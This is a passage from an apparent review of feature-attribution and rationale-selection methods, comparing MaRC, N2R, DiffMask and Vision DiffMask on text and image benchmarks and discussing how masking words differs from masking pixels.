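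| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley values | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Of the post hoc methods tested, MaRC agreed best with people. But people had marked 31.4% of the words on average, so a method that kept every word would have a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and a word F1 of about 0.48. The passage score is better evidence than word F1, although much of MaRC's lead on it comes from the method's preference for phrases. Without the reward for a long reach, MaRC's passage F1 fell to 0.091, while its comprehensiveness rose slightly to 0.535. Brinner and Zarrieß also chose the settings by how coherent the explanations looked.

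They then applied the same two faithfulness scores to 500 ImageNet photographs, averaging over four replacement values.

| Method | ResNet-101: sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | ViT-B/16: sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.260 | 0.605 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.640 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.641 | 0.261 | 0.641 |

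MaRC had the best sufficiency of all the methods on both networks, though on ResNet-101 it beat Grad-CAM by only 0.001. Integrated gradients had better comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that integrated gradients often give the highest scores to single pixels scattered over the image, and that removing key pixels in many places quickly degrades a classifier's predictions. MaRC's objective discourages selecting scattered pixels.

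Their explanation is plausible, but some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar speckled picture rather than from lost evidence, as Hooker and colleagues found when they removed random pixels. Repeating the test with ROAD's interpolation would help separate the two effects.

MaRC also shows how much a mask depends on the score it is chosen to maximise. For one animal photograph, maximising the label's probability gave a mask over the head and tail, which set the species apart from the other classes. When the score mostly ignored the other classes, the mask also covered the other parts of the animal that indicated the label.

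### Completing a rationale

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, criticize the usual training objective for selectors. Methods that follow Lei and colleagues select the rationale with the most mutual information with the label, in practice the one that gives the predictor the lowest loss. Liu and colleagues argue that this objective does little to complete a rationale once the selector has found most of it.

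Suppose a review contains two favourable phrases, and each adds 3 to the log-odds of "positive". The predictor's loss is 0.69 with neither phrase, 0.049 with one, and 0.0025 with both, so the second phrase lowers the loss by only a fourteenth as much as the first. If the selector has to keep 15% of the words, it has room for both phrases, but keeping irrelevant words in place of the second phrase raises the loss by less than 0.05.

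They measured this effect on beer reviews in which people had marked the evidence. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from the same review and ran a trained predictor on the result. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were kept, keeping more improved the loss and accuracy only slowly.

Their alternative, N2R, still trains the predictor on the labels, but it trains the selector to maximise the *norm*, or length, of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale. The norm is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. A trained network tends to respond strongly to patterns it has learned and weakly to others. In one of their examples, a layer turns the familiar input (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1), which has a norm of 1.73, and the unfamiliar input (0, 0, 0, 1) into zeros. In the beer test, the norm rose faster as the rationale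 neared completion.

The table compares N2R with the method of Lei and colleagues. Both kept about 15% of each input and used small networks for text. F1 measures how well the kept parts match the marked words in text or the bird's silhouette in photographs.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues: F1 | N2R: F1 | Lei and colleagues: accuracy | N2R: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 78.2% | 82.3% |
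| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Bird photographs | 35.0 | 49.1 | 81.3% | 86.5% |

With BERT and 10% of the words, the F1 score for appearance rose from 25.2 to 49.9. PLMR scored higher at a similar length in its own tests, so changing where in the network the selection happens may help at least as much as changing the objective.

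The task in the image experiment was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The selector was a U-Net, which outputs a value for every pixel, and the predictor was a ResNet-18. An ordinary ResNet-18 given the full photograph reached 85.0%, slightly less than N2R. In one example, the method of Lei and colleagues kept a large area of water and little of the bird, while N2R kept the whole bird. On average, though, only 46.1% of the pixels N2R kept were on the bird.

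Like other overlap scores, the silhouette score penalises a faithful mask if the predictor uses water to recognise waterbirds. A mask that closely follows the bird could also reveal a duck's shape, and an EVAL-X test would help detect this.

N2R no longer trains its selector on the predictor's loss, which removes the most direct reward for encoding the label in the mask. The selector might still encode the label, because a code that the predictor had learned could also produce a large norm. Adding the predictor's loss back raised the F1 score for beer appearance to 75.2, but it also restores the direct reward.

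Liu and colleagues compared N2R with several newer methods on text but only with the oldest one on images, because they considered the others unsuitable for image data. The bird result is good evidence that the norm improves the basic design, but not that N2R beats image methods such as P2P.

### From counting digits to counting squares

Vision DiffMask originated in a problem with minimal sufficient subsets. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient subset keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But the network needed every 8 and every 1 to answer correctly in general. A digit can therefore be removable even though the network used it, which they call *hindsight bias*.

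Their method, DiffMask, trains small networks called gates to predict from the classifier's hidden layers which words are unnecessary. DiffMask replaces those words in the input, runs the classifier again and requires its output to stay nearly the same. In the counting task, the gates with access to the hidden layer kept all the 8s and 1s and discarded the other digits.

In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) applied the method to vision transformers, using image patches in place of words. They also adapted the counting test, training a transformer to count the red squares in a 3 by 3 grid, which it did with perfect accuracy. They argue that a faithful explanation should highlight either the red squares or all the others, since either group determines the count. In their examples, only Vision DiffMask did so consistently.

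The text version of this test is stronger. De Cao and colleagues inspected the hidden layer to confirm which digits the network counted, then compared each method's attributions to that layer with those digits. The average divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for both exact search and integrated gradients. Nalmpantis and colleagues show example maps and assume that the transformer counts in a particular way, although it could use all nine squares.

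The Vision DiffMask paper reports a test on CIFAR-10 that removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When the least important patches went first, a higher score was better, and Vision DiffMask scored 21.8 against 17.8 for the best of three competing methods. When the most important went first, a lower score was better, and it scored 12.9 against 9.8 for the best competitor. The paper attributes the weaker second result to the method's nearly binary maps, which barely rank the patches inside the selection. In an image of an aeroplane, a competing method removed the fins first, while Vision DiffMask removed effectively random pieces of the plane.

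Training the adapted method was also unreliable. With some random starting weights it never converged, and if the first masks hid too much, it could end with the whole image hidden. Nalmpantis and colleagues adjusted the gates to hide about 30% of the image at the start of training.

### Words and pixels compared

The table sets out where the analogy between words and pixels holds and what supports each comparison.

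| Point | Words | Pixels | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of one unit alone | Often some | Almost none | Argued, with indirect measurements |
| Redundancy between neighbours | Probably lower | High | Measured for pixels, argued for words |
| Neutral replacement | Padding, in principle | Depends on the network | Argued for padding, partly measured for pixels |
| Human reference | Marked words | Mostly object outlines | Sizes of two text annotations measured |
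| Softening | Shortens word vectors | Dims pixels | Measured for pixels and for DNA, argued for prose |
| Selection after context has mixed in | No guarantee | No guarantee | Measured for images, partly for text |

Brinner and Zarrieß treat words and pixels alike, as units whose meaning depends on their neighbours. A reader who sees only the word "good", for example, can't rule out that "not" came before it. A single word can still be more informative than a single pixel, since "terrible" suggests a negative review and one brown pixel suggests nothing.

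Their results hint at a difference in degree. Integrated gradients, which often pick out isolated units, had a sufficiency score only 0.020 worse than MaRC's on text, but 0.148 worse on ResNet-101. The comparison isn't clean, because a film-review classifier has two labels and an ImageNet classifier has 1,000. The earlier reader studies have a similar flaw. People did far better with scattered words from film reviews than with scattered CIFAR-10 pixels, but they also had fewer labels to choose from.

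Pixels are redundant enough that hiding every other one barely affects an ImageNet classifier trained on images masked this way, as Vandenhirtz and Vogt showed. Hiding every other word could turn "not good" into "good". Text is also redundant, but often across separate phrases that express the same opinion, as in the beer reviews used by Liu and colleagues. Pixel redundancy is one reason to select superpixels, whereas words are already units that people recognise.

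Brinner and Zarrieß argue that padding is uninformative because training adds it to texts regardless of their content or label. Photographs have no comparable filler. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how blacked-out areas bias convolutional networks. In an example from that paper, reprinted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when many small areas were masked.

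A vision transformer can avoid this by leaving out the hidden patches, much as one leaves words out of a text. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of images that transformers classified correctly with patches left out, while a ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions. But each remaining patch carries a code for its position, so the transformer could detect where the gaps are.

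Masking text can also give the model unfamiliar input, because padding normally comes at the end of a text, not in the middle of a sentence. Many systems also stop the model from attending to padding, so it has little chance to learn that padding means nothing. De Cao and colleagues learned a replacement vector along with the mask rather than assume that an all-zero word vector was neutral. Nalmpantis and colleagues did the same for image patches because their transformer treated black patches as information.

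Text researchers have a more direct record than image researchers of what people consider evidence, but that record doesn't give a single correct answer. Two annotations of the same film-review data cover 7.2% and 31.4% of the words on average. If both covered those shares of every review, a method that matched the smaller one perfectly would have an F1 score of at most about 0.37 against the larger one.

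Image researchers usually rely on outlines, which show where the object is but not which part of it supports the label. In one exception, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked people to annotate the parts of both images and texts that support the label.

Neither kind of annotation shows what a model used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a test that does, which is to plant a word that predicts the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Schinagl and colleagues used the same idea when they planted a white circle beside sunglasses, and it works equally well for words and pixels.

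A word is either present in a text or absent, but a soft mask can still weight it by multiplying its vector by a number such as 0.25. In *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019) multiply each word's vector by its probability of being relevant to a rating. They prefer soft masks because one word can bear on several ratings. In "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" bears on the ratings for room, cleanliness and location.

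A soft mask scales a token's vector without changing its direction, so a network can amplify the vector as it can a dimmed pixel. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *What You Read is What You Classify*, where they apply an image-masking method to DNA, which their classifier reads in six-letter tokens. The classifier sorted sequences into four broad groups of organisms. Its accuracy, averaged over the groups, was 99.05% on full sequences and 98.39% under soft masks, but fell to 76.42% when they rounded the same masks to 0 and 1.

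The soft masks therefore seem to have left useful information in tokens they marked as less important. Part of the drop may come from the classifier's response to vectors of zeros, since even a fully masked sequence didn't initially give all labels equal probability. De Cao and colleagues count any mask value above 0 as a leak, so DiffMask's final score for a word is the probability that its mask value isn't exactly 0.

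DiffMask and Vision DiffMask choose a mask using hidden layers, where information from different words or patches has already mixed, but apply it to the input. The classifier's second run therefore receives no information about the masked words or patches except what the choice of mask reveals. De Cao and colleagues also describe a version that masks the hidden layers themselves, which they use instead to study where each layer stores the information needed for the prediction.

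The evidence that hidden layers mix information is more direct for images, where Aniraj and colleagues measured the spread of information. Yuan and Yu's similarity measurements for text don't show how much information about a discarded word remains in the representations of the other words.

*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) describes a method that selects words in a tweet as a rationale, then scores the patches of the attached image by how well their vectors match those of the selected words. Because the vectors come from an encoder that processes text and image together, a patch can match a word partly through information that came from the text. The heat map shows which patches match the rationale, but the classifier may have relied on other patches.
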